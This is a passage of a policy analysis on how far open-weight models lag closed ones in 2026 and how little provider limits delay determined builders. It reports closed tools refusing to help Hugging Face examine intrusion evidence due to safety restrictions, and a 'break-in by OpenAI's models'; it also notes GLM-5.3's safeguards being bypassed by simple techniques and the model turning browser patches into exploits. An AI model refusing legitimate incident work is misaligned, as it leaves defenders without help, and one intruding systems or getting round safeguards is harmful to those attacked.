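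Some open-weight models need little alteration. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can write complete software attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never got past Claude's. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, published the study, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

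Most people who use open-weight models don't run them privately. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, several American hosting companies quickly offered to run it for customers, according to 凤凰网's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026). A government could require such hosts to check customers and screen orders, as it could require of Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, thinks the US government could stop most use of open models. But it could not stop a determined person with ordinary technical skill from running one at home or renting a server in China.

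A small company can afford the equipment to run these models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, which take up 284 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs several servers.

### How well DeepSeek V4 writes software

DeepSeek released V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash in April 2026. It had added V4.1 Flash by October, when *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) surveyed the newest open models. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚OpenRouter发布2026最值得关注的“开源F4* reports that V4 Pro scored 80.6% and Flash 79.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software. The article describes Flash as the first open model that development teams used in their agents as a direct replacement for a closed one.

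CAISI tested V4 Pro independently and rated it lower. It used the public test and one of its own, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI has not published PortBench's tasks, so developers cannot train models for them.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
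| Overall score in five fields | 800 | 999 | 1,260 |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the unpublished one. The overall score comes from a statistical model in which a 200-point difference triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead on that score multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93% of the time if V4 Pro would solve it half the time.

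There is less evidence about AI research, which was not among CAISI's five fields. METR included research engineering tasks when it tested DeepSeek's mid-2025 models, and found them about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024. Coding scores are only a rough substitute for tests of AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compares new American and Chinese models on a benchmark that treats recursive self-improvement and software engineering as separate fields.

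However, many orders for agents do not require frontier research. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A furniture company that wants a business agent could probably start with one of these models today.

### Estimates of the lag

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score and find when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with a general index of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind it when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until the next strong open release, so the date of an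 estimate matters.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better, which gave an average lag of four months. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the average to six months.

Other estimates cover how far open-weight models lag in hacking, which involves a lot of programming. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and a shorter one in 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. Barry made a later estimate for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

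| Source | Period or date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, with some unpublished tests | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported by Clark | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 3 months |

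Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected. CAISI, a US government body, might like to find a large American lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, also found that the lag depends on the tests. It was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method may understate the lag, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

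Three to eight months is a reasonable range for how far open models lag behind closed ones in late 2026, and the higher end is more plausible for unfamiliar work. All of these estimates compare models that the public can use. AI companies have stronger models internally, so open models are further behind what those companies can build for themselves.

A few months is a substantial difference in ability at the current pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for METR that the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours. If open models follow the same curve *L* months later, their limit is

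27 × 2^(−*L*/3.6) hours,

which is about 15 hours for a lag of three months and 6 hours for a lag of eight. Either is long enough to write a useful part of an agent without help.

### The most that a limit can delay

Suppose an order requires an ability that closed models reach on a certain day and open models reach *L* months later. If every closed provider refuses the order from that day, a determined builder waits *L* months and then uses an open model. If the refusals start later, the builder waits only for what remains of *L*.

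For example, Fable 5.1 became available on 1 September, and open models matched its general level of ability on 4 November. A perfect limit in force from the first day would have delayed a builder who needed that level by 64 days, and one that started on 1 October would have delayed them by 34 days. A limit that starts now would cause no delay, at least by Raschka's index. A limit also wouldn't delay any order that an open model can already fill, which probably includes most orders for business agents.

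This calculation assumes that every closed provider enforces the limit. If one does not, the builder will use that provider and may not have to wait at all. The calculation also assumes that the builder can get the chips and has the skill to set up the model. Setup could take a small firm weeks, and some customers would never manage it, so their delay could be much longer than *L*.

The other large assumption is that the limit does not change the lag, *L*. The limit might lengthen the lag if it also prevented open developers from copying closed models through distillation, or shorten it if refused customers spent their money on open models. A rule that held back closed models altogether would let open models catch up, and after that it would not delay anyone who could use the open ones. In June, Mowshowitz estimated the American lead over Chinese models at about nine months and calculated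 that a two-month government review of each release would reduce it to seven.

### Cheaper every year

Money also keeps people from building things, and this barrier is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of a development job falls at the same rate, a job that costs *C* today will cost

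*C* × 13^(−*t*)

after *t* years. A $10 million job would cost about $2.8 million in six months, $770,000 in a year and $59,000 in two years. A builder with $1 million would have to wait about 11 months to afford it.

That stretches the estimate, which concerns the cost of getting answers from finished models. An AI development job also involves training, staff and real-world trials. If $2 million of the $10 million paid for things that do not get cheaper, the job would still cost $2.6 million after a year.

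The rate also varies widely between tasks. In Epoch AI's own example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This 750-fold fall is equivalent to more than 80-fold a year. For a job at the edge of what AI can do, the cost could instead fall more slowly than average.

The two calculations apply to different builders. The lag determines how long a limit delays a builder who can already pay. A builder with $1 million could not have afforded the $10 million job even without a limit, so the limit may add no delay. Falling costs mainly increase the number of builders a limit has to stop. If ten organisations would pay $10 million for a dangerous agent and 1,000 would pay $770,000, a limit that stops nine in ten misses one builder this year and 100 next year.

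### What people can do with a few months

The best evidence that delay can be useful comes from computer security. According to Fasano and colleagues, selected defenders had Claude Mythos Preview from April, about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. In that time, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

A standing limit can also be useful after the first few months. As long as the lag lasts, approved defenders have better models than people who must rely on downloads. A limit that also denied defenders access would lose its main benefit.

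Finding a fault does not protect users until they receive the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six versions, at about $1,000 each. Defenders who use their head start to write repairs but deliver them slowly can give attackers a list of faults to try.

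For general agents, nobody has an equivalent list of repairs to make. Banks could use a delay to learn to recognise accounts that no person supervises, and courts could settle who pays when such an agent breaks a contract. If they don't, a dangerous agent that arrives six months later will do much the same damage. A development limit that delays such agents by only a few months is therefore much more useful to a government that has planned how to use the time.

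### Customers who leave

Restrictions can also drive customers to models nobody can monitor. Wallstreetcn reports that the June US export order, which cut off Claude Fable 5, helped make Zhipu's GLM-5.2 popular with companies that wanted a dependable supply. These companies were not pursuing forbidden projects. Once a company has rebuilt its software around a model on its own servers, it has little reason to return, and the closed provider no longer has a record of what the company is building.

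凤凰网 reports that when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, some closed tools refused to help examine the evidence because of their safety restrictions. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on local machines, used it to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, and contained the attack.

Both cases are better evidence against broad or unpredictable restrictions than against all restrictions. Fable 5's limit on frontier development affected very little traffic by Anthropic's estimate, and blocked users have a fallback, so few customers would give up the best available model over it. The most likely to leave are the customers the limit targets and researchers whose work it keeps blocking.

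### Restrictions on releasing weights

A government could try to lengthen the lag by banning the release of weights for models above some level of ability, requiring tests before release, or making developers wait a set number of months after a closed model of similar ability appears. If every country enforced a four-month wait, *L* would grow by at most four months.

One country acting alone would achieve much less. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Chinese, so a US ban on releases would have added nothing to Raschka's 93 days. If only Chinese companies had stopped publishing weights, the leading open-weight model would have been Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind. That would have added 84 days, but only while American open models stayed that far behind.

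Neither government seems close to such a ban. Brand and Lambert report that China's commerce ministry proposed in October to require approval before developers share frontier models abroad, but open-source technology would be approved automatically. They think the reaction to the proposal was overblown, though officials could later use the same system to refuse approval. The US Department of Homeland Security has restricted DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement. That order does not stop a private company from downloading V4, and it is unclear how the order applies to American models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

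Many American companies oppose early restrictions. 凤凰网 reports that 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against them on 24 July. OpenAI and Google joined within days, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never called for a general ban and that ordinary open models have public value. He was worried about the most powerful ones because safeguards are hard to preserve after release, and he wanted mandatory safety tests for all powerful models.

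These positions follow commercial interests fairly closely. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to a closed one. But a ban would also harm people with no stake in either business. Researchers need a model's weights to read or change its activations, as Boddy and Joseph propose to do in measuring agency. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also adapt open models to their own needs and collaborate more easily. If only closed providers had strong models, independent safety researchers would need those providers' permission to study the models.

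Open models also keep prices down. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, and found that V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Flash was cheaper still, at $0.28 per million output tokens in June, compared with $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. Since anybody can host an open model, no single company can raise its price much or cut a customer off from it entirely.

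Tests before release would be less burdensome than a ban, but they would have to be stricter than those for a closed model. The provider of a closed model can add a classifier when somebody finds a new danger, while the developer of an open one can't change the copies people have already downloaded. The tests should therefore measure what the model can do after somebody has removed its refusals and trained it further. A regulator could exempt any model that is no more capable than the best one already available for download, because blocking it would delay nobody. This would leave researchers and small companies with a wide choice of models and restrict only the few developers who are about to release a more capable one.
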